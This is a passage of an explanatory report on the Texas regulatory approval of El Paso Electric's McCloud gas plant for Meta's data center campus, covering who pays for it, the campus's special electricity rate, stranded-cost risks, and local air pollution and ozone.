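The city argued that the need for McCloud after 2029 depends on how much the data center grows. If the campus reaches one gigawatt by then, El Paso Electric will need McCloud and a good deal of other capacity. If Meta stopped at about 440 megawatts, new lines and power plants could take over Region 2 within a few years, and the campus might no longer need the plant. Meta's decision to build the full gigawatt strengthens the utility's case, though less than servers in operation would.

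The city also pointed out that Wurldwide will start drawing power from the main system before McCloud starts operating. Until then, the campus will depend on the same power plants as everyone else in El Paso. If McCloud is late, Meta will have to delay Region 2 or ask for more power from a system already short of capacity.

The city believes El Paso Electric did not adequately study the plant's reliability, Enchanted Rock's experience or the performance of similar projects. McCloud will be the largest plant Enchanted Rock has built, according to Cleanview, and an unusual one for a company that specializes in protecting sites from outages. A backup generator may run for only a few days a year, whereas each of McCloud's engines will run for the equivalent of about 24,000 hours at full power over five years if they share an average load of 198 megawatts equally.

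The large number of engines answers this objection in part, because dozens could fail at the same time without interrupting the supply. Speed and Meta's willingness to pay do not answer it. The remaining risk is that the engines wear out faster than expected or share a defect. Breakdown rates in the first year would be a better test than the plant's total capacity. If Enchanted Rock has to take more than about 300 engines out of service at once, the plant will be unable to meet even its initial load.

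The financial arrangement is also new. Joshua Rhodes, an energy researcher at the University of Texas, told Argus Media that there was not "much precedent" for a utility-owned plant that serves one customer for a limited time. Regulators will have few earlier cases to follow when the bridge period ends.

### Whether El Paso Electric considered anything but gas

El Paso Electric said in its application that it and Wurldwide had "explored options" for adding power quickly. It rejected solar with batteries because, it said, solar needed too much land, and large gas turbines because they would take too long. Neither reason involved comparing costs.

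Tomblin told the El Paso Times in 2024 that Meta required solar or other renewable power for the campus, and in 2025 a representative of the utility told state regulators that the data center would probably use solar. By January 2026, Tomblin was saying that the center "wants power around the clock" and that this was hard to provide "with just renewables and storage". That is a reasonable objection to using only solar and batteries, but it does not apply to solar combined with gas.

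The State Office of Administrative Hearings heard the evidence on July 8 and 9, 2026, according to the City of El Paso's *City Continues Advocacy for Ratepayer Protections* (2026). Two administrative law judges issued their recommendation on September 23. City officials said the judges found that El Paso Electric had not adequately considered alternatives or shown that McCloud was the most cost-effective option, according to Ramirez's *City Council authorizes ongoing negotiations to protect ratepayers* (2026).

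The city opposed the utility in the case, so its summary could be selective. But Pskowski (2026), in *Texas Electric Utility Only Considered Gas*, also reported that the utility had considered only gas. This is consistent with the application if "considered" means estimating an option's cost and performance. El Paso Electric named solar and explained why it would not fit beside the campus, but did not study it as a serious alternative.

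The judges still recommended approving the plant, provided that customers other than Meta's data center were protected from its costs.

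## How Texas regulators approved the gas plant

The Public Utility Commission approved the McCloud plant on December 3, 2026, about a year after El Paso Electric applied. Walton reports that the approval requires Meta to pay all costs associated with the plant. For most of the year, the main dispute between the utility and the City of El Paso had been how long that protection would last and which costs it would cover.

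### What El Paso Electric had to prove

Under the state's Public Utility Regulatory Act, the commission may grant a certificate of convenience and necessity only if it finds the project "necessary for the service, accommodation, convenience, or safety of the public". Commissioners weigh factors including whether existing service is adequate, whether customers need more, how the project would affect the utility, and whether it would probably improve service or lower costs for consumers in the area. They also consider community values and the environment. The act gives the factors no fixed weights, so weakness on one does not automatically rule out approval.

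As the applicant, El Paso Electric had the burden of proving that McCloud more likely than not met the test, so gaps in its evidence counted against it. The city did not have to design a better plant or prove that a cheaper one existed. The commission could grant the certificate, deny it, or grant it with conditions.

McCloud did not fit this test easily. Utilities usually justify a new plant by the needs of their whole service area, as El Paso Electric did for Newman 6 in 2020, but McCloud would serve only the campus during the bridge period. The case for need therefore rested on the campus needing more power than the main system could supply by 2027, and on the utility's duty to serve every customer in its territory.

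A certificate does not determine what customers will pay. As Perez noted in January, El Paso Electric still had to file a rate designed to recover McCloud's costs from Meta.

### The application and the city's intervention

State regulators were already worried about who would pay before the utility applied. According to Texas Standard's *Meta to build $1.5 billion data center in Northeast El Paso*, Commissioner Courtney Hjaltman raised the concern in 2025 that other customers could end up subsidizing the campus. El Paso Electric then promised in writing that it would "provide evidence" against a subsidy the next time it sought to raise rates. That promise helped settle the special rate for the first phase of the campus, which the main system will supply, but the subsidy question had to be resolved separately for McCloud.

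El Paso Electric filed the McCloud application in December 2025. On January 6, 2026, the city council discussed it in a closed session and voted unanimously to intervene, and the city filed its motion the next day. According to Inside Climate News, an intervenor can submit testimony and make legal arguments. It also gets access to supporting documents, which council member Chris Canales said was why the council joined. Canales was already concerned about the years after the bridge period, and told Perez that he did not want new gas generation to become part of the utility's "normal portfolio".

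Jacob Reyes, the utility's spokesperson, said he was "disappointed" that the city had intervened after approving the incentives that brought Meta to El Paso. The two decisions don't necessarily conflict, because a city can want a data center and still object to its residents paying for the power plant. The council also had few other ways to act. It could not change the 2023 development agreements on its own, as the city later acknowledged, but it could argue for binding terms in the certificate case.

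### The amended application and the cost left after five years

El Paso Electric had to amend its application after Meta announced in March 2026 that it would build the full gigawatt. The larger forecast made the need for more power easier to prove, but it also drew attention to what would happen to the plant later. Argus Media reported that, once it had expanded the grid, the utility planned to request approval to connect McCloud and add its cost to "jurisdictional cost of service and retail rates", meaning the bills of customers in general. The filing did not specify who would pay whatever was still owed on the plant.

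That amount could be anything from zero to several hundred million dollars, depending on how quickly Meta pays for construction. Suppose the plant costs $551.8 million, the city's figure, and the utility recovers it in equal parts over 20 years. At the end of a five-year bridge period, 15 years of payments would remain:

$551.8 million × 15 ÷ 20 = about $414 million

That is an average of $900 for each of El Paso Electric's 460,000 customers, before financing costs, fuel and maintenance. If Meta paid off the whole plant during the bridge period, it would owe about $110 million a year for construction, and none of that cost would be left to transfer. The 20-year schedule is only an assumption, but it shows why a promise that Meta would pay "all costs" for five years did not satisfy the city.

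### The city asks for a denial

Before the hearing, the city and El Paso Electric tried to negotiate a settlement that they could ask the commission to approve. City Attorney Karla Nieman said in June that the city had proposed protections for families and businesses and that the utility "chose not to provide those assurances". The city then filed testimony asking the commission to deny the application.

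Much of that testimony concerned the choice of plant and the alternatives to it. Because of the burden of proof, the city's complaint about missing studies was a legal argument as well as a practical one. Nieman accused the utility of skipping "the analysis Texas law and regulations require". The city also worried about the months before McCloud starts, when the campus will depend on the main system. A promise limited to the plant's own costs would not cover that period.

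Nieman asked the commission to deny the application "as proposed", which did not rule out accepting the same plant on different terms. The City of El Paso said settlement talks were still open on July 7, the day before the hearing. Lopez described the city as a driving force in getting the hearing held. The parties presented evidence and testimony over two days to the State Office of Administrative Hearings, an agency separate from the commission.

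### The judges' recommendation

The city expected a recommendation in October, but the two administrative law judges issued theirs on September 23. Ramirez reports that they recommended rejecting the application for McCloud unless protections kept other customers from paying to build or run it at any time in its working life. El Paso Electric would have to return to state regulators and show that those customers should pay before it could shift any of the costs to them.

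El Paso Electric had promised that Meta would cover the plant's costs during the bridge period, and the judges extended that protection to the years after it.

This is probably also why they recommended approval despite finding the utility's case on alternatives and cost inadequate. An overpriced plant harms the people who pay for it. If Meta asked for the plant and is the only one paying, the missing cost studies matter much less to everyone else, but only as long as the protections last.

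The protections for other customers might not last for the plant's whole life, because the judges left El Paso Electric a way to ask for a change. But under the judges' condition, the utility could not charge those customers for McCloud unless it presented evidence in a later case to justify doing so.

By then, El Paso Electric might reasonably argue that taking over the plant could be cheaper for a growing city than building a new one, if Meta had already paid for much of it. But the engines would have had up to five years of heavy use, and Meta might be glad to pass them on. Regulators would need to look closely at the price and the condition of the engines.

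### The city's counteroffer

On September 28, the council authorized the city attorney to continue settlement talks and make a counteroffer that the city called a "full hold harmless". The judges had just recommended most of what the city wanted, but the commission could still reject or weaken their proposal. That February, the commission had approved a modified version of the judges' recommendation in El Paso Electric's rate case, according to the City of El Paso. El Paso Electric also had a reason to negotiate, because the judges had recommended that the commission deny the plant if it did not impose protections.

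The counteroffer went further than the judges' conditions by including costs that would never appear in McCloud's accounts. The city's example was the potential loss of credits from "off-system sales". When El Paso Electric has spare power, it can sell some to other utilities, and part of the revenue reduces its own customers' bills. If the campus uses that power, there is less to sell and the credits shrink. Other customers then pay more, even without being charged for a new power plant.

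An invented example gives a sense of scale. Suppose the campus uses 100 megawatts that the utility would otherwise have sold for 2,000 hours a year, at a profit of $20 per megawatt-hour, and customers would have received all of the profit:

100 MW × 2,000 hours × $20 = $4 million a year

That is a little under $9 per customer. It is much less than the possible cost of the plant itself, but it would recur every year and be hard to spot on a bill. This protection would also be harder to enforce, because someone would have to estimate how much power El Paso Electric would have sold without Meta.

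It is unclear whether the utility accepted any part of the counteroffer before the commission voted.

### The December decision and its main condition

After judges issue a proposal, the parties can respond in writing before the commissioners take up the case at an open meeting, according to a State Office of Administrative Hearings (2025) letter about an application by another utility, Entergy Texas. In the McCloud case, the commission voted on December 3, four days before its deadline for a final order.

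The city had also opposed the Newman 6 unit in 2020 and lost. OK Energy Today's *Texas Public Utility Commission OKs El Paso Electric power plant project* (2020) reported that the three commissioners approved it unanimously in less than a minute, without comment. The city failed to stop McCloud too, but it did get a version of its central demand. The approval now requires Meta to be responsible for the plant's costs. Before, that responsibility rested on the utility's plans and public assurances.

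The decision also follows the judges' main recommendation. It differs most clearly from the city's June position that the application should be denied. It is harder to compare with the September counteroffer. "All costs associated with the plant" should cover construction, including any overrun, and gas, maintenance and financing. It does not naturally cover lost credits from power sales, or the cost of serving the campus from the main system before McCloud starts. A "full hold harmless" would need separate terms for those.

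The written order is the place to check how strong the protection is. A few details matter more than the general promise:

- Whether the condition lasts for the life of the plant, as the judges recommended, or ends when the plant connects to the grid.
- Which company has to pay. Wurldwide could transfer the site or its contracts, so a guarantee from Meta itself would be safer than a promise from a subsidiary.
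- Who covers the unpaid balance if Meta closes or shrinks the campus early.
- Who pays to repair worn-out engines or dismantle the plant.

If the order makes Meta responsible but doesn't require a guarantee, El Paso Electric's owners could bear the loss after a default, or the utility could ask the commission to let it charge ratepayers for part of the loss. The commission could refuse, but an explicit rule against such a request would give ratepayers more certainty.

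### Why the commissioners turned to lawmakers

Walton reports that regulators also called on state lawmakers to address the cost issue. They probably did so because a condition in one certificate protects customers from the costs of only that plant. The commission would have to work out the terms again for the next data center, and future commissioners might disagree. A law could set a common rule for plants that a utility builds at one customer's request, including who pays once the customer no longer needs the plant.

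Texas legislators wrote Senate Bill 6, which sets rules for large power users, mainly for the ERCOT grid. On June 10, 2026, Governor Greg Abbott told the commission and ERCOT to protect residential ratepayers from data center costs. Abbott released the agencies' response in July, according to Lopez (2026) in *Texas utility agencies say they're taking action to protect ratepayers*. The directive can set the agencies' priorities, but only legislators can change the test for a certificate.

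Some lawmakers already wanted to revise the certificate process. In August the commission approved more than 400 miles of power lines for Oncor, a large Texas transmission company, although the state Senate and some House members had asked it to wait for reform (Texas Tribune, 2026). It likewise approved the McCloud plant before the legislature could act. The next regular session begins on January 12, 2027, so waiting for a new law would have meant missing the December deadline and probably the plant's planned 2027 start.

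A new law could pass while Enchanted Rock is still installing engines. It might not apply to a certificate the commission has already granted, but it could govern a later request to include McCloud's costs in customers' rates.

### What could still change

Under Texas administrative law, a party normally has 25 days after the commission signs an order to ask for a rehearing. If the commissioners signed by the December 7 deadline, requests would be due around the start of January. The city could ask for broader protections, or El Paso Electric could object to a condition. ERCOT's *PUCT Meeting* lists commission meetings on January 14 and 29, 2027, when the commissioners could discuss any request. A request fails automatically if they neither act on it within 55 days of the order nor extend the time.

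A party that loses at that stage can appeal to a state court in Austin. The court would check whether the commission followed the law and had enough evidence for its findings. It could send the case back to the commission, but it would not choose a different power source for the campus. An appeal would not automatically stop construction. El Paso Electric could keep building, at the risk of losing the case, unless the court suspended the commission's order while it considered the appeal.

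The plant also needs approval from the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality, the state's environmental regulator.

The bigger decision for ratepayers may come when El Paso Electric asks to connect McCloud to the main grid, which would need new approval from the commission. The utility should ask before the bridge period ends, which could be as late as 2032. If Meta keeps paying for the plant after it is connected, other customers would still be protected from its cost. If El Paso Electric also asks to add the plant's remaining cost to everyone's rates, the commission will have to decide whether the December 2026 condition still holds.

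## Who pays for the electricity supply

Meta must pay all costs of the McCloud plant under the December 2026 approval, but the campus will also draw its first 220 megawatts from El Paso Electric's main system, at a special price that the PUC approved in 2025. Whether other customers pay more depends on both arrangements and on what happens when they expire.

### How spending becomes a bill

A regulated utility cannot charge whatever customers will bear. The PUC works out how much revenue the company needs in a year:

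Revenue = operating costs + taxes + depreciation + (unrecovered investment × allowed return)

Depreciation spreads the price of a plant over its expected life. The return pays interest to lenders and profit to the owners. Suppose a utility builds a $100 million plant that should last 20 years, and regulators allow an overall return of 7.5%. In the first year customers owe $5 million in depreciation and $7.5 million in return, before any fuel, wages or taxes. The return shrinks as they pay off the plant, but over 20 years it totals about $79 million, on top of the original $100 million. A promise to cover "construction costs" is therefore worth much less if it leaves out the return.

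The PUC then divides the total among classes of customers, such as households and large industrial users. El Paso Electric's *Texas Rate Tariffs* explains the charges on a typical business bill. A customer charge covers metering and billing, an energy charge depends on the kilowatt-hours used, and larger users also pay a demand charge for the plants and wires kept ready to serve them. A separate fuel charge recovers the cost of fuel and purchased power.

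Full rate cases are slow, so Texas also allows surcharges between them. One is the distribution cost recovery factor, which lets a utility adjust its rates periodically for changes in certain distribution costs, according to *Direct Testimony of Adrian Hernandez*. The City of El Paso (2026) reported in February that the PUC had refused El Paso Electric's request to use it to collect another $20.8 million a year. Such surcharges could pass costs of serving the campus on to customers before a full review of the utility's finances.

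### The price for power from the main system

El Paso Electric applied for the campus's economic development rate in August 2024. The city, the PUC's staff, an association of industrial customers and a local steel company, Vinton Steel, took part in the case. All of them signed a settlement in April 2025, so there was no hearing.

The rate lets El Paso Electric negotiate a price with the customer, as long as it covers at least the utility's incremental cost, which is the extra cost of serving that customer. A data center that paid only that cost would not raise anyone else's bill, but it would contribute nothing toward the existing plants, lines and offices that all customers share. According to the proposed order from the Public Utility Commission of Texas, El Paso Electric designed the actual charges to recover the full expected cost of the power. It based them on costs from a rate case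 that ended in 2022, before it planned most of the new plants and lines it now needs.

El Paso Electric's *Schedule No. 33A Large Economic Development Service Rate* (2025) lists the charges that took effect in August 2025. The table applies them to Region 1, the first phase of the campus, assuming a monthly peak of 220 megawatts and a 90% load factor.

| Charge | Calculation | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
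| Demand, June to September | 220,000 kW × $13.42 × 4 months | $11.8 million |
| Demand, October to May | 220,000 kW × $10.53 × 8 months | $18.5 million |
| Energy, summer weekday afternoons | 103 million kWh × $0.15102 | $15.6 million |
| Energy, all other hours | 1,631 million kWh × $0.00264 | $4.3 million |
| Total | | $50.2 million |

That comes to about 2.9 cents per kilowatt-hour before fuel, surcharges and taxes. Almost a third of the bill comes from about 520 summer afternoon hours, when El Paso uses the most air conditioning. A customer could save a lot of money by cutting its use during those hours, but a data center with a 90% load factor rarely does. El Paso Electric's revised schedule took effect on December 30, 2025, so current charges may differ.

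The schedule applies to data centers with peak demand above 50 megawatts, with no upper limit. If the main system later supplies several hundred megawatts more, the same price could apply to that power, even though the new plants supplying it might cost more per megawatt than the older ones.

The schedule also offers a cheaper option for a customer that contracts for renewable power through the utility and subtracts it from its own use in each 15-minute interval. This option lowers the demand charge by 42% but adds a transmission charge on the renewable power. What Meta pays depends on whether it has chosen this option. The parties to the settlement kept the right to contest the separate tariff for the renewable power.

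### The safeguards in the settlement

The special rate lasts at most five years from the start of service, unless El Paso Electric extends it and regulators agree. Those five years are separate from McCloud's bridge period. The City of El Paso expects the data center to draw power from the main system before McCloud opens, so the special rate could run out before the bridge period ends. The parties did not agree on how to divide costs after the special rate ends.

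El Paso Electric must leave the campus's dedicated costs out of two surcharges, the transmission cost recovery factor and the generation cost recovery rider. When the PUC reviews either surcharge, it will consider whether serving the campus caused any increase in costs. Ratepayers could still pay for plants and lines that El Paso Electric builds for all customers but would not have needed so soon without Meta.

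Within 90 days of each anniversary of first service, El Paso Electric has to review the incremental cost of serving the campus and send a report to the PUC's staff and the other parties. It can mark the report as confidential, in which case the city would still see it but residents might not.

The utility is due to present its promised evidence that other customers are not subsidizing Meta in its first general rate case after service begins. If Meta's rate turns out to be a discount, state law bars the utility from passing the cost of serving Meta on to other customers.

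What counts as a subsidy depends on the comparison. For example, a hypothetical utility has a peak demand of 2,000 megawatts and fixed costs of $600 million a year, which it divides among customers by their share of peak demand. A data center then adds 200 megawatts to the peak.

| Fixed costs the data center adds | Data center pays | Existing customers pay | Change for existing customers |
|---|---|---|---|
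| $40 million | $58 million | $582 million | $18 million less |
| $60 million | $60 million | $600 million | None |
| $100 million | $64 million | $636 million | $36 million more |

In the last row, the data center pays the same price per megawatt as everyone else. Other customers still pay 6% more, because the new equipment costs more than the old and everyone pays the average cost. El Paso Electric could therefore show that Meta pays its full share and still leave other customers worse off. A better test would compare the utility's costs with and without the campus.

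### How the 80% rule works

A utility has to keep enough capacity for a customer's highest use, even in months when the customer needs much less. El Paso Electric proposed to bill the campus each month on at least 75% of its highest measured demand. The settlement raised this minimum to 80%.

Suppose the campus peaks at 200 megawatts in August but only 100 megawatts in November:

200 MW × 80% = 160 MW

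At the 2025 price of $10.53 per kilowatt, the November demand charge would be about $1.68 million. A bill for 100 megawatts would have been $1.05 million.

The rule is limited because the rate schedule counts only peaks from June through September of the past 12 months. If the campus reached 200 megawatts for the first time in December and fell to 100 in January, El Paso Electric would bill it for 100 megawatts in January, provided its peak the previous summer was no higher than 125. An August peak stops counting the following August. The utility also resets the record of past peaks when a customer starts taking renewable power under the separate tariff.

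### The changes proposed in 2026

The settlement required El Paso Electric to update the special rate within 90 days of the final order in its general rate case. The utility has asked to amend the rate, and the city council has authorized the city attorney to join the case, according to the City of El Paso's July 2026 press release, *City Council Authorizes Intervention in El Paso Electric Economic Development Rate Case*.

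The update is mainly meant to replace the costs from 2022 with those the PUC approved in February 2026. That decision raised El Paso Electric's rates generally, so the charges for the campus will probably rise too. The city plans to check whether the proposal complies with the settlement, protects other customers and fits with the utility's other rates for large users.

Those other rates include one that El Paso Electric promised in the settlement, for customers with a peak above 40 megawatts and a load factor of at least 85%. It must contain "financial protections" for the utility and its other customers, but the parties left the details for later. If this rate is more expensive or stricter than Meta's special rate, the difference will be a good measure of how favorable Meta's rate is.

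### The bill for McCloud after the bridge period

If El Paso Electric connects McCloud to the grid after the bridge period, the balance left to recover will depend on the repayment schedule. The illustration below extends the earlier 20-year example to other schedules and adds an overall return of 7.5%. It again uses the city's cost figure of $551.8 million and equal annual depreciation, and excludes fuel, maintenance and taxes.

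| Repayment period | Meta's payment in year one | Unpaid after five years | Payment due in year six |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | $152 million | Nothing | Nothing |
| 10 years | $97 million | $276 million | $76 million |
| 15 years | $78 million | $368 million | $64 million |
| 20 years | $69 million | $414 million | $59 million |
| 30 years | $60 million | $460 million | $53 million |

A longer schedule lowers Meta's early payments but leaves a larger balance for someone to pay later. The rate that El Paso Electric files for McCloud should show which schedule the utility has chosen, years before anyone has to decide what to do with the plant.

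The next table shows who would pay the $414 million in the 20-year case. The figures for the case without a hold-harmless condition assume that the PUC lets El Paso Electric recover the whole balance and divides it by share of peak demand. They also assume that other customers' peak demand is still at its record of about 2,300 megawatts.

| Campus after five years | With a lasting hold-harmless condition | Without one |
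|---|---|---|
| Uses 1,000 MW | Meta pays $414 million | Campus pays $125 million, other customers $289 million |
| Uses 440 MW | Meta pays $414 million | Campus pays $66 million, other customers $348 million |
| Has closed | Meta pays if its guarantee holds; otherwise the loss should fall on El Paso Electric's owners | Other customers pay $414 million |

If the campus had closed by year six, the $59 million due that year would cost El Paso Electric's 460,000 customers an average of about $10.60 a month each. Households would probably pay less and businesses more.

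Ratepayers would get a power plant for their money, but it is doubtful that it would be a good buy. The $414 million price works out to about $1,130 per kilowatt for engines that had already run for five years, while Newman 6 cost about $950 per kilowatt new. On the 10-year schedule, the price would fall to about $750 per kilowatt, which might be reasonable if the engines were in good condition and the city needed the capacity.

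Joshua Rhodes, the University of Texas researcher, told Argus Media that even with construction paid off, regulators would still have to decide who pays to operate and maintain the plant once it joined the wider system. Fuel is probably the largest of these costs. If El Paso Electric recovered the cost of McCloud's gas through its ordinary fuel charge, other customers could end up paying to run inefficient engines that Meta had bought. According to Ramirez, the condition the judges recommended also covers operating costs, so other customers would not pay them unless the PUC later allowed it.

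Regulators have put off a similar question before. In the general rate case that ended in 2022, El Paso Electric and the other parties agreed to leave any unpaid cost of certain retiring plants to a future case, according to the Public Utility Commission of Texas' *Final Order*. That was a practical way to settle, but by the time such a case arrives, the utility has already spent the money and regulators can only decide who bears the loss.

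### If Meta leaves or uses less power

A "stranded cost" is the unpaid cost of equipment that nobody needs any more. The campus could create one if it doesn't grow as planned, shrinks or closes.

The 80% rule doesn't protect against the first possibility, because it is based on how much power the campus has used. If El Paso Electric built enough for 440 megawatts and Meta never used more than 100, the utility would bill it for 100. Some utilities instead charge for the capacity a customer has reserved. AEP Ohio, for example, requires new data centers to pay for at least 85% of the power they signed up for, even if they use less.

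If the campus did grow and then shrank, the rule would help for about a year. Suppose demand fell from 200 megawatts in September to almost nothing in October. The campus would owe demand charges on 160 megawatts until the following August:

160,000 kW × [(8 × $10.53) + (3 × $13.42)] = about $19.9 million

After that it would move to the rate for smaller data centers. Building 200 megawatts of generation at the price of Newman 6 would cost about $190 million, so the extra charges would cover only a small part of a new plant.

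The rate schedule does not set an exit fee for a customer that closes its account, though a separate contract could. Meta's leases have an initial term of only four years. If that term begins when the first computing capacity opens in 2028, Meta will have to decide whether to extend the leases in about 2032, when McCloud's bridge period is also due to end. Meta's guarantee of part of the property's value protects the owners of the campus, but not El Paso Electric or its customers.

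Meta has committed billions of dollars to the site, which gives it strong reasons to stay. But AI companies' plans change quickly, and a utility usually pays for its equipment over decades. A guarantee from Meta itself, a minimum payment based on reserved capacity and a fee for leaving early would all protect ratepayers better than the 80% rule does. Any such terms would most likely be among the "financial protections" in El Paso Electric's new large-user rate.

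### The governor's directive and the White House pledge

In his June 2026 directive, Governor Greg Abbott said data centers must operate in ways that "reduce costs for residential electricity customers" (Lopez, 2026, *Gov. Abbott directs ratepayer protections from data center infrastructure costs*). The economic development rate's floor of incremental cost does not meet that standard, because it only keeps the campus from adding to other customers' bills.

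Abbott told the PUC that data centers should pay for the electric infrastructure they need, and that the commission should develop further protections with ERCOT. In July the two agencies said they were already requiring data centers to pay for transmission lines built to serve them and to contribute toward lower household bills, Lopez reported. They also described a new screening process for grid connections and rules to stop large data centers from diverting existing power away from ERCOT. Those rules do not help El Paso, which does not get its power from ERCOT.

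The city asked the PUC to close this gap. The City of El Paso's *City Urges State to Extend Data Center Ratepayer Protections to El Paso* (2026) summarizes its four requests:

- Confirm that the directive applies to Texans outside ERCOT.
- Write separate rules for utilities outside ERCOT.
- Apply the governor's principles in current and future cases about El Paso Electric.
- Recommend that any new law protect customers across the whole state.

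The PUC partly met the third request in December, when it made Meta responsible for McCloud's costs. A rule for all utilities outside ERCOT could also cover shared lines and the next data center. Without such a rule, the city has to pay lawyers and experts to argue for protections in each case.

The directive has had some effect even without new legislation. In July, Abbott said the developer Diode Ventures had dropped a proposed data center in East Texas after saying the project did not meet his requirements. But political pressure works best before construction starts, and Meta's campus is well past that stage.

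The White House also backs a Ratepayer Protection Pledge, which asks big technology companies to pay for their own data centers' electricity supply. Argus Media found that the McCloud arrangement was in line with the pledge because Meta would pay for the plant during the bridge period, but noted that El Paso Electric's filing left much of the long-term risk for regulators to divide later. The pledge can't settle how that risk is divided, so if El Paso Electric asked to raise rates, ratepayers would need to point to a PUC order, a rate schedule or a contract.

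### The general rate increase of 2026

El Paso households are about to pay more for electricity, mainly to cover investments that El Paso Electric made before Meta broke ground on its campus in October 2025. In January 2025, the utility asked for a general rate increase to recover about $1.55 billion of these investments. The projects date from 2021 to 2024 and include Newman 6, according to KVIA.

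According to the City of El Paso, El Paso Electric originally asked for $93 million more a year from its Texas customers, which would have added about $22.39 a month to a typical household's bill. The PUC reduced the increase in February 2026. It set the allowed profit on the owners' investment (the return on equity) at 9.4% instead of the 10.7% the utility wanted, and required customers in New Mexico to share the cost of Newman 6. If the owners' money finances half of a plant, the lower return saves customers about $650,000 in the first year for every $100 million invested in the plant.

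KVIA's *Public Utility Commission of Texas approves lesser El Paso Electric rate increase* reported a total reduction of about $60 million, or 65% of the request. The city expected the monthly increase for a typical household to fall by 39%, to about $13.71. Both figures were early estimates, but they suggest that the cut helped households less than other customers. El Paso Electric's *Rate Case FAQs* now lists an average increase of about $13 a month, starting in late 2026.

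Bills may also rise for reasons that have little to do with Meta. Under El Paso Electric's *Schedule No. RCES Rate Case Expense Surcharge* (2026), customers are paying for the rate case itself over two years from May 2026. In June, El Paso Electric (2026) asked for another surcharge, about $1.72 a month for a typical household, to pay for capacity from the Milagro and Buena Vista solar facilities and Milagro's batteries. It said it was already incurring those costs.

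The campus could affect bills more noticeably after El Paso Electric's next general rate case. By then the utility may want to recover the cost of the new 345-kilovolt lines and the solar and battery projects due in 2028. If the campus is already taking power at the special rate, El Paso Electric will also have to present its evidence that no other customers are subsidizing the campus.

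## Air pollution, carbon emissions and the renewable energy pledge

People in and around Northeast El Paso will breathe exhaust from the McCloud plant. Its engines will run day and night on natural gas for up to five years, with no other power source to take over. They will emit nitrogen oxides, carbon monoxide and fine particles, which pollute the air nearby, and carbon dioxide, which warms the climate wherever it is emitted. Meta has promised to match the campus's electricity use with renewable energy, which can compensate for the carbon dioxide but will not reduce the local pollution.

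### Local pollutants and how to control them

State filings put local pollution from Meta's site at relatively low levels, according to *New Mexico and El Paso Spent Millions on Climate Plans* (2026), an investigation by El Paso Matters and ProPublica republished by The Gilmer Mirror. Shaolei Ren, an engineering professor at the University of California, Riverside, told the reporters that even a small increase could harm people living near or downwind of the site. One such community is Chaparral, New Mexico, directly across the state line, but New Mexico can regulate air quality only within its own borders.

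Published accounts of McCloud do not give its emissions in tons, so "relatively low" is hard to judge. Emission standards for gas engines provide a rough range. The table applies two of these standards to the plant, first at an average output of 198 megawatts, the expected load of Region 2, and then at its full 366 megawatts all year. Tons are US tons of 2,000 pounds.

| Standard | Nitrogen oxides, expected load | Nitrogen oxides, full output | Carbon monoxide, expected load | Carbon monoxide, full output |
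|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal limit for new gas engines of this size | 2,560 tons | 4,740 tons | 5,130 tons | 9,480 tons |
| California's limit for small generators | 61 tons | 112 tons | 87 tons | 160 tons |

The plant has to meet the federal limit but not California's, which is about 40 times stricter for nitrogen oxides. The filings' description suggests that its emissions would be much closer to the second row. Typical emission rates for gas engines suggest that the plant would also emit between 85 and 170 tons of fine particles a year at the expected load.

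Exhaust treatment accounts for most of the difference between the rows. Nitrogen oxides form when the heat of combustion makes nitrogen and oxygen in the air react, and carbon monoxide forms when fuel burns incompletely. A three-way catalyst, the device used in gasoline cars, removes most of both. It works only if the engine keeps the ratio of fuel to air within a narrow range, and it wears out with use. Engines that burn a mix with more air need a different system, which injects ammonia or a similar chemical.

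It is unclear which controls McCloud will have. El Paso Electric has to use several methods at its existing turbines, including water injection, low-emission burners and an ammonia system. McCloud can't use water injection because its generators run without water. The operator will have to keep whatever method it uses working on 813 engines for years of nearly continuous use, so the testing schedule in the permit matters about as much as the limit.

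The state's 2020 *Preliminary Determination Summary* for another El Paso Electric gas project lists proposed yearly limits of 2,250 tons of nitrogen oxides, 3,542 tons of carbon monoxide and 177 tons of the finest particles. The permit covers several turbines, and the plant may never reach these legal limits. McCloud would add a few percent of the 2,250 tons of nitrogen oxides each year if it used good catalysts, but more than 2,250 tons if it emitted as much as federal rules allow.

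### How the exhaust can form ozone

Ozone high in the atmosphere blocks ultraviolet light, but at ground level it irritates the lungs and is the main ingredient of smog. Engines do not emit it directly. They emit mostly nitric oxide (NO), which turns into nitrogen dioxide (NO₂) in the air. Sunlight then splits the nitrogen dioxide, and the loose oxygen atom joins an ordinary oxygen molecule:

NO₂ + sunlight → NO + O

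O + O₂ → O₃ (ozone)

The leftover nitric oxide can destroy ozone by taking an oxygen atom back, so these reactions alone would not produce much smog. But as volatile organic compounds from fuel vapor, solvents and plants break down, they turn nitric oxide back into nitrogen dioxide without using up ozone, so ozone accumulates. McCloud will run every day, including the hottest days of summer. Ozone often builds up on those days, according to objections that Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, made to another Texas gas plant.

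The chemistry also means that ozone can fall right beside a source of fresh exhaust and rise some distance downwind. Texas Administrative Code's *Permits for Grandfathered and Electing Electric Generating Facilities in El Paso County* exempts certain older power plants from a limit on nitrogen oxides if state or federal regulators find that cutting those emissions would raise the county's ozone. The exemption is conditional, so it is not evidence that more nitrogen oxides would be harmless. Predicting McCloud's effect would require a model of the local air that includes wind and other sources.

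El Paso already has a serious ozone problem. Inside Climate News' *Ambitious Climate Proposition Faces Fossil Fuel Backlash in El Paso* reported 40 unhealthy ozone days in 2022 and said the American Lung Association regularly ranks the El Paso and Las Cruces area among the country's worst. Vehicles were the largest source of air pollution, and the Newman gas plant and the Marathon refinery were the largest industrial sources. *2023 El Paso NOx Emissions*, a chart from the state environmental regulator, TCEQ, attributes 58% of nitrogen oxides to vehicles and other mobile sources, 29% to large industrial sites and 13% to smaller sources. But its caption describes the figures as statewide, so they may not be El Paso's.

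The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can designate an area as "nonattainment" if it exceeds the federal ozone standard of 70 parts per billion, averaged over eight hours. El Chuqueño's *March Meeting, Reports Flag Paso del Norte Air Pollution Trouble Spots* described El Paso County and neighboring Sunland Park, New Mexico, as having that designation, but a federal appeals court appears to have struck down the county's in 2023. It is unclear whether the EPA has made a new one, though the agency's current list of nonattainment areas would show this.

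The answer could change which rules McCloud must meet. A new plant of this type usually faces a full federal review if it could emit 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. In a nonattainment area the threshold is 100 tons or less, and a plant above it must use the strictest controls and offset its emissions by obtaining cuts elsewhere. Even at California's limit, McCloud would emit 112 tons a year at full output, so it would need a cap on its running hours or still cleaner engines to stay under the lower threshold.

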